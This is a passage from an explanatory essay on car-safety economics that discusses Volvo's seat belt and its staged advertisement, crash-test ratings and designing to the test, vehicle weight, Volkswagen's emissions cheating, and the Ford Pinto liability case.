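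It is less clear that the three-point belt itself won customers for Volvo. The company admits that buyers were sceptical at first. In 1965 its dealers' association gave Bohlin an award for the previous year's best sales-enhancing feature, but the award was for a seat, not the belt. Competitors were also slow to copy the belt. Klippan, a large Swedish belt maker, adopted Volvo's design in 1964, and Swedish rules excluded the Y-type belt in 1966. Bohlin wrote that his 1967 study received substantial attention from rule-makers in Australia and in the United States, where the federal belt requirement took effect in 1968. Regulation therefore helped to spread the design, and as it spread, the belt stopped setting Volvo apart from its competitors.

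Volvo's safety reputation has lasted, but it has not made the company large or reliably valuable. Volvo sold a record 763,389 cars in 2024, less than 1% of the world market. Ford bought the business for about $6.5 billion in 1999 and agreed in 2010 to sell it to the Chinese carmaker Geely for $1.8 billion. A slump in the car industry explains part of that fall. These figures are consistent with Volvo attracting a minority of buyers who care a great deal about safety, like the high-θ passengers in Savage's model, but they don't isolate the effect of safety from the effects of styling, price or reliability.

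Those buyers may also be safer drivers, which complicates any comparison of death rates. Bohlin reported that in 1979 about 9 occupants died for every 100,000 Volvos in use in Sweden, against 19 for all cars. About 90% of people in Volvos wore belts, compared with 80% in the average car. If belts cut deaths by 68%, the difference in belt use alone would lower the rate from 19 to about 16, which is less than a third of the gap. Stronger or heavier cars, the age of the drivers and the distances they drove may each explain much of the rest. The difference in belt use was larger in the United States, where a 1978 government survey found 44.6% of Volvo drivers wearing belts, against 18.5% of motorists generally.

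Volvo has done well in independent safety data, but so have several other makers. The Swedish insurer Folksam compares injuries in the two cars involved in the same collision, which controls for some differences between crashes, and larger Volvos have done well in its ratings. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found nine 2011 models with no driver deaths between 2009 and 2012. One was the Volvo XC90, and the others came from Audi, Honda, Kia, Lexus, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Toyota. Volvo's S60 was also one of the few cars to do well in the first IIHS small-overlap crash test, in 2012.

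### The 1990 monster-truck advertisement

In October 1990 Volvo ran American advertisements in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars and crushed all of them except a Volvo 240 estate. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo's roof with steel and wood and weakened the roof supports of some of the other cars. Volvo said the scene re-created a real event in Vermont.

The attorney general of Texas, where the filming took place, sued. Volvo withdrew the advertisements, published corrections in newspapers and paid the state $316,250 for its investigation. Volvo's advertising agency, Scali, McCabe, Sloves, gave up the Volvo account, which was worth about $40 million. In 1991 Volvo and the agency each agreed to pay $150,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges of deceptive advertising.

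The 240 may well have had a strong roof, but viewers could not tell that from a test staged by Volvo's side. Years of real crash research had given Volvo a good safety reputation, which made the claim believable and the deception easier. The payments were small compared with the advertising budget, and they came only after the advertisements had run.

### Safety decisions up to 2026

In the late 2000s Volvo set a goal that by 2020 nobody should be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo. It later concluded that better equipment would not be enough while people drove too fast, drunk or distracted. From 2020 it limited its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph), even though it risked losing customers who wanted a faster car. The cap protects people outside the car as well as buyers, but it probably prevents few crashes, because speed limits in nearly every country are far lower.

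Volvo is still developing Bohlin's belt. Its electric EX60, introduced in January 2026, has a "multi-adaptive" version that uses sensor data to adjust the belt's force to the occupant and the crash. The new belt has 11 force settings, up from three in earlier belts.

Volvo has also removed equipment it had promoted as a safety advance. Its electric EX90 came with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and can detect objects in the dark. Volvo had estimated that lidar could reduce accidents causing death or serious injury by up to 20%. In 2025 it dropped the sensor from its 2026 models, saying that supply was at risk and that the supplier, Luminar, had failed to meet its contract. No rule required lidar, so Volvo could remove it without permission, and buyers had no independent figure for how much protection they were losing.

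## Crash-test ratings and what they leave out

Ford's customers in 1956 had no way to compare how well rival cars would protect them in a crash. Crash-test ratings later made this possible. An outside organization crashes a car of each model under standard conditions and publishes a score, which gives carmakers a reason to pay for protection that buyers can't see in a showroom. Carmakers have much less reason to pay for protection that the tests don't measure, and for years the tests measured almost nothing about the danger a car poses to other people.

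### Three rating programmes

A 1972 law directed NHTSA to give car buyers comparative information on crash safety. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) dates the resulting programme to 1978 and its first frontal tests to 1979. Taxpayers fund the programme. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph while instruments in the dummies record the forces on their bodies. According to the National Academies, which reviewed the ratings for Congress in the 1990s, NHTSA simplified its results after a congressional request in 1992. The ratings have used a five-star scale since then.

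Until 2011 the frontal stars depended on two readings, one for the head and one for the chest. NHTSA turned each into a chance of serious injury and combined them:

P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>head</sub>)(1 − p<sub>chest</sub>)

A car earned five stars if P, the chance of injury to the head, the chest or both, was 10% or less. With a 5% chance of injury to the head and 5% to the chest, P is 9.75% and the car gets five stars. If the chest figure rises to 6%, P is 10.7% and the car gets four.

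American insurers run a second programme. Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959, and it has published its own crash-test ratings since 1995, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. More than 100 insurers now support it, and IIHS's *Membership* puts their share of US private car liability premiums at 94%. Insurers don't sell cars themselves, and they gain when cars become safer because they pay many of the bills after a crash.

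*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) explains how IIHS scores its original side test. A 1,500 kg barrier strikes a stationary car at 50 km/h. IIHS measures how close the car's central pillar ends up to the middle of the driver's seat, and takes readings from the dummy's head, neck, torso and pelvis. The structure and each body region receive a grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor, with each body region graded by its worst reading. IIHS then uses a system of demerits to combine the five grades into one. Cars with good enough grades across all the tests win a "Top Safety Pick" award, or the higher "Top Safety Pick+".

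Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997. Its members and European governments fund it, and it tests about 90% of models, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*. Capital One's *What Is Euro NCAP* notes that carmakers can also sponsor tests of their own models, so Euro NCAP is less independent of the industry than IIHS. A car that only just met the legal minimum would earn about one star out of five. One of the first cars tested, the Rover 100, received one star for protecting adults. It sold poorly afterwards and Rover soon withdrew it, though the design dated from 1980 and might have been withdrawn soon anyway.

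Ratings have improved greatly under this attention. About half the cars in the first IIHS frontal test were marginal or poor, and nearly all have been good since the 2013 model year. IIHS reports that the share of good ratings in the side test rose from about 20% to 99%. Carmakers achieved this partly by fitting side airbags that protect the head, before a federal rule made them effectively compulsory. IIHS also found that drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. Some of that difference may arise because careful drivers choose cars with better ratings.

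The spread of automatic braking is harder to credit to ratings alone. When NHTSA began recommending one form of it, fewer than 5% of vehicles had a system that met the agency's requirements. Over 80% of 2023 models did. But carmakers representing more than 99% of the US market had also promised NHTSA and IIHS to make automatic braking standard.

### What a good rating does for sales

Cars with good ratings may also be better in other ways, so it is hard to tell how many sales the rating itself brings. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, addressed this problem by using changes in the rules for IIHS awards. Each year IIHS decides which test results a car needs. In 2018, for example, one of the eight tests did not count towards the award, and in 2019 a car needed at least an "acceptable" result in it. One car could therefore have an award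 while another with identical test results did not, only because they were from different model years.

The researchers applied this idea to new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. In simplified form, their model is

log(sales) = β × award + test results + car model + city, make and year

where "award" is 1 for a winner and 0 for any other car. Because the model already allows for a car's result in every test, β should capture only the effect of the award. The estimate is about 0.11, so an award raises a model's sales by about 11%. Criteria from earlier years had no clear effect on current sales, which is what one would expect if the award itself was responsible.

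Part of the 11% increase in sales comes from promotion, since dealers and manufacturers advertise a car more heavily once it has won. This hardly matters to a manufacturer deciding whether to pay for a stronger body, because the extra sales are real either way. But the figure doesn't mean that 11% more buyers had looked up the crash tests.

Duong and Scott's estimate of how many deaths the winning cars prevent is not usable as it stands. They report that an award is associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the risk of a death in a two-car collision, from a baseline of 0.11%. That would be an impossible fall of 160%. A later calculation in the paper uses 0.018 percentage points, a fall of 16%, so the first figure may have a misplaced decimal point.

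IIHS has also surveyed car dealers. In May 2013 it published results for small SUVs in a new frontal test. The Subaru Forester did well, and the Jeep Patriot earned the lowest grade. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports what managers at 275 dealerships for each make said over the following weeks.

| | Subaru | Jeep |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers who saw more interest in the tested model | 75% | 12% |
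| Dealers who had more customers mention safety | 61% | 8% |
| Sales of the tested model, week after against week before | +14% | −2% |
| Sales of all the maker's models | +11% | +1% |

The good result seems to have helped Subaru, although the company had also just launched a redesigned Forester. The poor result did not obviously harm Jeep. If that is typical, carmakers gain from doing well in a test but can do badly without losing many customers, and those whose buyers care least about safety have little reason to improve.

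Sales in a single week are weak evidence. An earlier study, *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012), found that S60 sales rose by 41% from the week before a good crash-test result to the week after. But the week before had been slow, and compared with the week before that, the rise was about 16%.

Simple grades also hide differences that might matter to buyers. Most cars earn four or five stars from NHTSA, and a car that barely qualifies as "good" looks the same as one far above the cutoff. Liu and colleagues combined crash-test measurements with death rates to build a continuous score, then simulated what buyers would have chosen if they had seen it. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. This estimate assumes that carmakers wouldn't change the cars they sell. They might respond to a finer score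 by spending less on safety, though Liu and colleagues think the response would have to be large to cancel the gain.

Their theoretical argument helps explain which safety research a rating encourages carmakers to fund. A carmaker whose model falls just short of a threshold has a strong reason to improve it, because a small change would raise its grade. Beyond the threshold, further protection earns the carmaker nothing, because buyers cannot see it. In terms of Savage's model, buyers will pay for extra safety only up to the top of the scale.

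A rating stops helping buyers choose once most cars get the top score. According to *Tougher IIHS Crash Test Could Mean Fewer Top Safety Picks* (2012), 95% of the cars that NHTSA tested in 2007 had five stars for frontal crashes. The agency made its tests harder for 2011 models, but the National Consumers League now calls the stars "a mere participation trophy". IIHS raises its standards more often. When it added a roof-strength test, the number of award winners fell from 94 in 2009 to 58 a year later. According to Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award*, NHTSA updates its tests less often because it must go through a long policy process and hear from the industry before it can change anything.

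### Designing to the test

By 2012 most models had been earning good grades for years in the original IIHS frontal test, which involves 40% of the car's width. IIHS then introduced the "small overlap" test, in which only the outer 25% on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, as when a car clips a tree or the corner of another vehicle. The impact misses most of the structure that carmakers had built to absorb a frontal crash. Small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats of cars with good ratings in the older test.

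IIHS began with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal (2012) lists two as good (the Acura TL and Volvo S60), one as acceptable, four as marginal and four as poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. Mercedes-Benz objected that the test represented an "unusually severe and correspondingly uncommon accident scenario". A car's price evidently had not indicated how it would perform in a type of crash that nobody had yet rated.

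Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. When its researchers crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only the Hyundai Tucson protected its front passenger well enough for a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

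The Toyota RAV4 was the one rated poor, and the barrier pushed 13 inches further into its cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. The Nissan Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that both cars had different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up worse on the passenger's side, so even an expert could not have found their weakness by looking.

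Carmakers had some innocent reasons to fix the driver's side first. Every car has a driver, many have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged this approach if it let carmakers improve more models sooner. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. When IIHS repeated the older 40% test on the passenger's side with the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, it found little difference between the two sides. Countries where people drive on the left already ran that test on the right-hand side of the car, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test. IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs were rated good in one later round.

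A rating can also lead carmakers to design for a more severe crash than most people experience. About 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds than NHTSA's 35 mph test. A structure stiff enough for a severe crash may protect people less well in a milder one than a softer structure would. In *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market*, Hoffenson, Frischknecht and Papalambros (2012) simulated what would happen if carmakers designed their SUVs for a different test speed.

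| Speed of the frontal test | Expected serious injuries a year |
|---|---|
| 30 mph | 4,274 |
| 35 mph | 4,910 |
| 40 mph | 5,718 |

On these figures, an easier test would reduce serious injuries by 13%. The simulation assumes that carmakers design mainly for this test, but they must also satisfy IIHS and federal standards. It also counts injuries rather than deaths, and the few crashes above 35 mph probably cause a large share of the deaths. The result is a reason to doubt that a harder test always makes cars safer, but it is not enough to show that 35 mph is the wrong speed.

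### Weight and the other driver

A crash into a fixed barrier imitates a head-on crash with an identical car, so the weight of the car largely drops out of the result. On the road it does not. If two cars meet head-on and lock together, the change in the first car's speed is

Δv<sub>1</sub> = V × m<sub>2</sub>/(m<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub>)

where V is the speed at which they approach each other and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses. Suppose that each is travelling at 40 mph, so V is 80 mph. If they weigh the same, each changes speed by 40 mph, just as it would against a wall. If one weighs 3,000 pounds and the other 5,000, the lighter car changes speed by 50 mph and the heavier by only 30. The heavier car's occupants are safer because the people in the lighter car take more of the impact.

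NHTSA tells buyers to compare its overall scores only between cars of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other. IIHS's *2026 Top Safety Picks* also warns that a small car with an award may protect its occupants less well than a bigger car without one.

Duong and Scott used Texas crash records to estimate how much a vehicle's weight endangers people in the vehicles it hits. They assumed that the other vehicle's weight is close to random, because drivers do not choose whom they collide with. Each extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of death by 31%. An earlier study by Anderson and Auffhammer, *Pounds That Kill* (2014), put the increase at 47%. The cars in that study were much older, with an average model year of 1992, and newer cars may protect their occupants better in a collision with a heavy vehicle.

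Customer demand does not correct this kind of external harm. A buyer who wants to be safe has a reason to choose a heavier car whatever other people drive, but when everyone does so, the advantage over other drivers disappears and the cars on the road are heavier. Economists call this an arms race. People also buy large cars for space, so it is difficult to say how much of the demand comes from wanting to be safe.

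Duong and Scott argue against including weight in crash-test ratings, even though it would give buyers a truer picture of their own risk. In their simulation, if ratings included weight, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier when the fleet was 100 pounds heavier. They value the additional deaths among other road users at about $213 million a year, with a range of $174 million to $363 million depending on how fast new cars are assumed to replace old ones. Unlike in Akerlof's used-car market, which fails because buyers know too little, more accurate information here would help each buyer but leave others on the road worse off.

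### Pedestrians

Pedestrians have even less influence over which cars others buy. About 4,100 pedestrians died on American roads in 2009, about 7,500 in 2022 and about 7,100 in 2024. Larger vehicles are only one possible cause of the increase, along with faster roads, poor lighting and distracted drivers. But IIHS researchers have found that vehicles with tall or blunt fronts are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit.

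Euro NCAP has included pedestrian protection in its overall star rating since 2009. The United States acted later, and only after Congress required it. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) adopted most of Euro NCAP's method, which measures how badly the front of a car would injure a person at various points of impact. However, NHTSA will tell buyers only whether a car has passed.

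NHTSA planned to start with 2026 models. The carmakers' trade association asked for a delay of at least a year, partly because the agency had not yet published its test procedures, and NHTSA postponed the change to the 2027 model year. The association also complained that a pass mark would not let buyers tell a very good car from an adequate one and would give carmakers no reason to make gradual improvements. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about coarse grades. Comparative ratings may take longer still, as PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 proposal to delay updated ratings for crash protection and for vulnerable road users by two years.

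IIHS has gone further in its awards. Every 2026 winner must have, as standard equipment, a braking system that performs at least acceptably in pedestrian tests, and the higher award requires a good result (IIHS, 2026). By late March, 63 vehicles had qualified. Insurers have a financial reason to include this test because their liability policies cover people their customers injure. Liability law therefore gives pedestrians some influence over a rating meant for car buyers. However, none of the 2026 criteria covers a vehicle's weight or the shape of its front.

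### Volkswagen's emissions software

The carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side at least protected drivers. Volkswagen went further and cheated on an exhaust test for its diesel cars. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the official test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

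Volkswagen advertised the cars as "clean diesel" and charged customers who cared about pollution for an improvement that existed only in laboratory tests. Owners could not smell or feel that it was missing on the road, and the harm fell mostly on other people.

The test was a legal requirement, so the software deceived regulators as well as buyers. The deception came to light because researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagen models far above the limit. American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal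 charges and agreed to a further $4.3 billion in penalties.

This kind of cheating would be difficult in a traditional crash test, because a steel body cannot detect that it is in a laboratory and change how it behaves. Automatic braking, however, depends on software. NHTSA gives a car credit for automatic braking when the manufacturer attests that the car passes the test, although the agency also collects results from test laboratories.

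## The Ford Pinto and product liability

The Pinto, a small car that Ford sold in the United States from 1970 to 1980, had a fuel tank that could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. Buyers had no crash-test rating to consult. The pressure on Ford came instead from journalists, regulators and product liability law, which lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker. The Pinto became the standard example of a company weighing lives against profits. Part of that story is wrong, but Ford did sell a car whose tank had failed the company's own tests.

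### The fuel tank

Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice-president, wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the magazine investigation that made the car notorious, reported that Ford scheduled just under 25 months to develop it instead of the usual 43. Ford was therefore making the production tools while engineers were still crash-testing prototypes.

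The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes the Pinto's design in detail, though the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the people suing Ford. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. The bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and the rear of the body lacked the reinforcing members that Ford used in its overseas cars. A rear impact could push the tank forward against the differential housing (the casing around the gears in the middle of the axle), which had exposed bolt heads that could puncture it. The filler pipe could also tear away from the tank, and gaps could open in the floor and let fuel into the cabin.

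Ford's engineers found these faults by testing. When they crashed a production Pinto into a fixed barrier at 21 mph, the filler pipe came out and a bolt head punctured the tank. According to Mother Jones, Ford ran 11 rear-impact tests before production, at an average of 31 mph, and the tank stayed intact in only three cars, all modified. *1978*, an account of the later recall, adds that Ford had helped fund a university study that recommended moving fuel tanks above the rear axle.

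The court listed the changes that could have protected the tank.

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Side and cross members to stiffen the rear | $4.20 |
| Rear axle with a smooth differential housing | $2.10 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Shield between the differential housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Shock-absorbing "flak suit" for the tank | $4.00 |
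| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Tank above the axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

Stiffening the rear, smoothing the axle housing, improving the bumper and adding crush space would together have cost $15.30. The court accepted evidence that these changes would have kept the tank safe when a full-size Ford hit the car at 34 to 38 mph, and that a tank above the axle would have survived an impact at 50 mph or more.

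Ford had commercial reasons to keep the design. One of its engineers told Mother Jones that "safety isn't the issue, trunk space is", because a tank above the axle would leave room for only one set of golf clubs. Another said that an extra $25 in production cost could price a subcompact out of the market. Customers could judge the trunk and the price in a showroom but could not see the bolts on the axle housing. They were also unlikely to hear about the danger from other owners, because fires were rare even in crashes. Parsons (1990), in *Motor Vehicle Fires in Traffic Crashes*, a study for NHTSA, counted about three fires for every 1,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes.

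### The cost-benefit memo

The most famous document in the case is a Ford memorandum, "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires". Mother Jones printed the memorandum's central calculation in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
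| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars modified | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks modified | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Total cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The table contradicts the popular story that Ford used this calculation to decide that paying for Pinto deaths was cheaper than fixing the car. Its heading refers to a rollover test, in which engineers turn a car over and check for leaking fuel, and not to rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles are roughly a year's American sales by all manufacturers, whereas Ford never built more than about 544,000 Pintos in a year. The $200,000 is a rounded version of a figure that NHTSA published in 1972, after the Pinto had gone on sale in 1970.

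Ford's safety office sent the memo to the Department of Transportation to argue against a proposed rule. The $200,000 was an estimate of what a death costs society, not a prediction of what Ford would have to pay in court.

The memo was still a weak argument against the rule. A burn specialist told Mother Jones that about ten people suffer burns for each one who dies, but Ford had assumed only one. Counting 1,800 injuries at $67,000 each raises the total benefit to $158 million, more than the cost, although many of the extra burns would presumably be less serious. According to the magazine, $11 was also too high, since a rubber bladder would have cost $5.08. That correction alone would not reverse the result, because 12.5 million bladders would cost $63.5 million, still more than the benefit Ford had estimated. With Ford's other numbers unchanged, the rule would have broken even if each life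 were valued at about $690,000.

A report that Ford managers discussed at a product review meeting in April 1971 comes closer to the legend. It estimated the cost of meeting proposed fuel-system standards and recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add flak suits or bladders to the affected cars. The report put no price on lives, but it did propose delaying protection to save money, and Ford's managers already had the crash-test results.

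### The lawsuit, the recall and the criminal trial

In May 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her, when the car stalled. A Ford Galaxie braked but hit the Pinto at 28 to 37 mph, and the Pinto filled with flames. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns to his face and body and needed many operations.

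Their case was still awaiting trial when Mother Jones published its article in 1977. The magazine estimated that Pinto fires had killed between 500 and 900 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. It also accused Ford of delaying Standard 301, the federal rule on fuel systems, for eight years. By its account, Ford argued first that car fires were rare, then that rear-end collisions were rare, and finally that the victims would have died from the impact anyway. Regulators commissioned new research to answer each objection. A version of the standard had covered frontal crashes since 1968, but it did not cover rear impacts until the 1977 models.

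Ford met the new requirement by putting a plastic shield between the tank and the axle, a part that Mother Jones priced at one dollar. A 1977 Pinto with the shield passed NHTSA's rear-impact test. Ford had tried the same idea before production began.

In February 1978, after a six-month trial, a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Gray's family received about $560,000. The judge then told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial, and in 1981 the appeal court upheld that reduction. *Driven to Safety*, a report that argues for the value of lawsuits, wrongly says that the appeal court awarded the $125 million. The *L.A. Times* made the same mistake in 2010, as Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) pointed out.

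The appeal judges wrote that an award small enough to "be simply written off" as a business cost would deter nobody. They noted that the federal penalty for breaking a car safety standard was capped at $800,000 for a related series of offences. The $3.5 million award was also small for Ford, at about 0.05% of its net worth and 0.36% of its 1976 profit. The opinion gives these figures as 0.005% and 0.03%, which are roughly ten times too small.

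Ford owed about $6.6 million for this one crash, slightly less than the cost of fitting the $15.30 repair package to all of the roughly 480,000 Pintos built in 1972. Ford faced more than a hundred lawsuits over rear-end crashes in Pintos, so liability could in principle have made the safer design the cheaper one. But after losing before juries, Ford preferred to settle, and Mother Jones reported that the settlements had not seriously cut into the car's profits. Ford's insurance covered only amounts above $2 million, so the company paid most ordinary settlements itself.

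Punitive damages were also unavailable when a victim died instantly. California did not allow relatives to claim them for a wrongful death, and the victim's estate could claim them only if the victim had survived the crash, even briefly. LexPlug's *Ford Motor Co. v. Superior Court* summarizes another 1981 decision, in which a court applied this rule to the parents of a Pinto passenger who had died instantly.

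NHTSA had meanwhile reopened its own investigation. On 8 May 1978 it made an initial finding that the Pinto had a safety defect, and in June Ford agreed to a recall. *PE10-031 Docket Submission* (Ditlow, 2011) reproduces Ford's report, which covers an estimated 1.4 million Pintos and near-identical Mercury Bobcats. Ford wrote that it disagreed with the agency's finding but would fit a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield in front of the tank, work that took less than an hour. Ford acknowledged in a bulletin to dealers that bad publicity had made customers anxious.

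Owners could not have the work done until September. In August, three teenagers died after a van hit their Pinto in Indiana, and a grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide. Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles to the small town of Winamac because of local hostility, according to Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the prosecution in 1980. The maximum fine was only $30,000, but a conviction could have hurt Ford far more by damaging its reputation. The jury acquitted the company in March 1980.

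The scandal did surprisingly little to stop people from buying Pintos. Ford built about 225,000 in 1977, 189,000 in 1978 and 199,000 in 1979. Production had fallen much further between 1974 and 1975, before the scandal. The comparison is imperfect because, by the time of the scandal, new Pintos had the shield and Ford had started selling another small car, the Fiesta.

### What Schwartz disputed

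The law professor Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of the accepted story was false, including its account of the memo's purpose and the number of victims. NHTSA knew of 38 rear-end crashes in which a Pinto had leaked fuel or burned, with 27 deaths and 24 non-fatal burn injuries. Those were only the cases that had reached the agency, so the true death toll may be higher, but it would have to be almost twenty times higher to match even the lower estimate in *Mother Jones*.

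The Pinto was not an unusually deadly car overall. WardsAuto, drawing on Schwartz, gives death rates of 310 for the Pinto, 313 for the Toyota Corolla, 374 for the Volkswagen Beetle and 405 for a small Datsun. The Autopian explains that these are deaths from all causes per million cars in 1975–76. Schwartz also found that Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on the road and 1.9% of cars in fatal accidents involving fire.

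The Pinto's fuel tank was also in a common position. Ford's 1971 report shows that nearly all the company's cars had a flat tank under the luggage compartment. In Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests of 1973 models, a Pinto leaked fuel after another car hit it from behind at 38.5 mph, and so did a Chevrolet Vega hit at 39.8 mph.

These figures show that the Pinto wasn't a rolling firebomb, but not that its fuel tank was safe. Twenty-seven deaths among more than two million cars is at most 14 per million over about seven years. A defect that caused so few deaths would barely change a total of 310 per million, so the Pinto could have had a bad tank and still had an ordinary death rate. Schwartz accepted that it did somewhat worse than other subcompacts on deaths from fire after a rear impact, and that this was legally important.

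Much of the evidence in *Grimshaw* also withstands his critique. Ford knew that the tank failed at about 20 mph and had cheap ways to improve it, but put the car on sale without them. The Pinto's ordinary death rate makes the case more troubling for buyers, because even someone who had studied the accident statistics for small cars would have found no reason to avoid it.

### Does liability make products safer?

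*Driven to Safety* credits lawsuits with half a century of improvements to cars, including better-protected fuel tanks. The Pinto's chronology only partly supports this. Ford added the fuel-tank shield before the *Grimshaw* verdict, for the 1977 model year, when the federal standard required it. The recall came four months after the verdict, but it also followed a magazine exposé and a finding by NHTSA. Lawsuits probably mattered most because they brought evidence into open court, including Ford's crash tests and testimony from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, that senior managers had known about the danger.

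Research across many industries is also mixed. For *Designing Safer Products*, Eads and Reuter (1983) interviewed officials at nine large manufacturers and concluded that liability influenced design more than any other outside pressure. But the influence was vague, because companies learned that they might be sued without learning how careful they needed to be. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes a similar problem with lawsuits over inadequate warnings, for which engineers had no stable standard to follow.

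*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers with different liability costs. At average costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but at very high costs it discouraged innovation. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with firms responding to lawsuits over design. The study did not measure whether the resulting products injured fewer people.

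Studies that do count accidents are less favourable to liability. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok studied a 1994 American law that exempted makers of small aircraft from most claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Accidents involving these aircraft became less likely after the exemption began, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to recover money from the manufacturer. However, the aircraft had been built at least 18 years earlier, so the result is only weak evidence of how liability affects the design of new ones.

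*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) compared accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, in American states before and after they limited various kinds of lawsuit. It associated the changes between 1981 and 2000 with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. States that limited lawsuits may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed, and the total reflects the behaviour of doctors and consumers as well as manufacturers.

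Engineers in a heavily regulated industry may see lawsuits as a distraction. Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, maintains that aircraft makers improve safety to keep the public's trust, and that much of their spending on litigation does nothing for safety. His example is a programme for ageing aircraft, which the industry and government set up without any threat of litigation after part of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore off in 1988. Cosgrove was a Boeing engineer, so his opinion is informed but not impartial. He also quotes a manufacturer's letter urging staff to keep writing to one another about safety problems despite the prospect of lawsuits. The manufacturer evidently saw a real danger that they would stop, and documents like Ford's 1971 report give engineers a reason to write less down.

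Regulation of fuel tanks was not a clear success either. Parsons compared cars built before and after the upgraded Standard 301, using records of more than 14.5 million police-reported crashes in five states and a national file of fatal crashes. The standard had reduced fires in car crashes by 14%, which would mean about 3,900 fewer fires a year once every car complied, and it cost $9.70 per car. But Parsons found no significant reduction in fires in fatal crashes. An earlier NHTSA evaluation had estimated that the standard saved about 400 lives a year, but it used only three years of data from one state. Up to half of the recorded fires may have started before the crash, and no fuel-tank standard would prevent those.

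### GM's ignition switch

GM's response to its faulty ignition switches is a test of whether the Pinto verdict taught carmakers to act quickly on known defects. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and power steering and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash.

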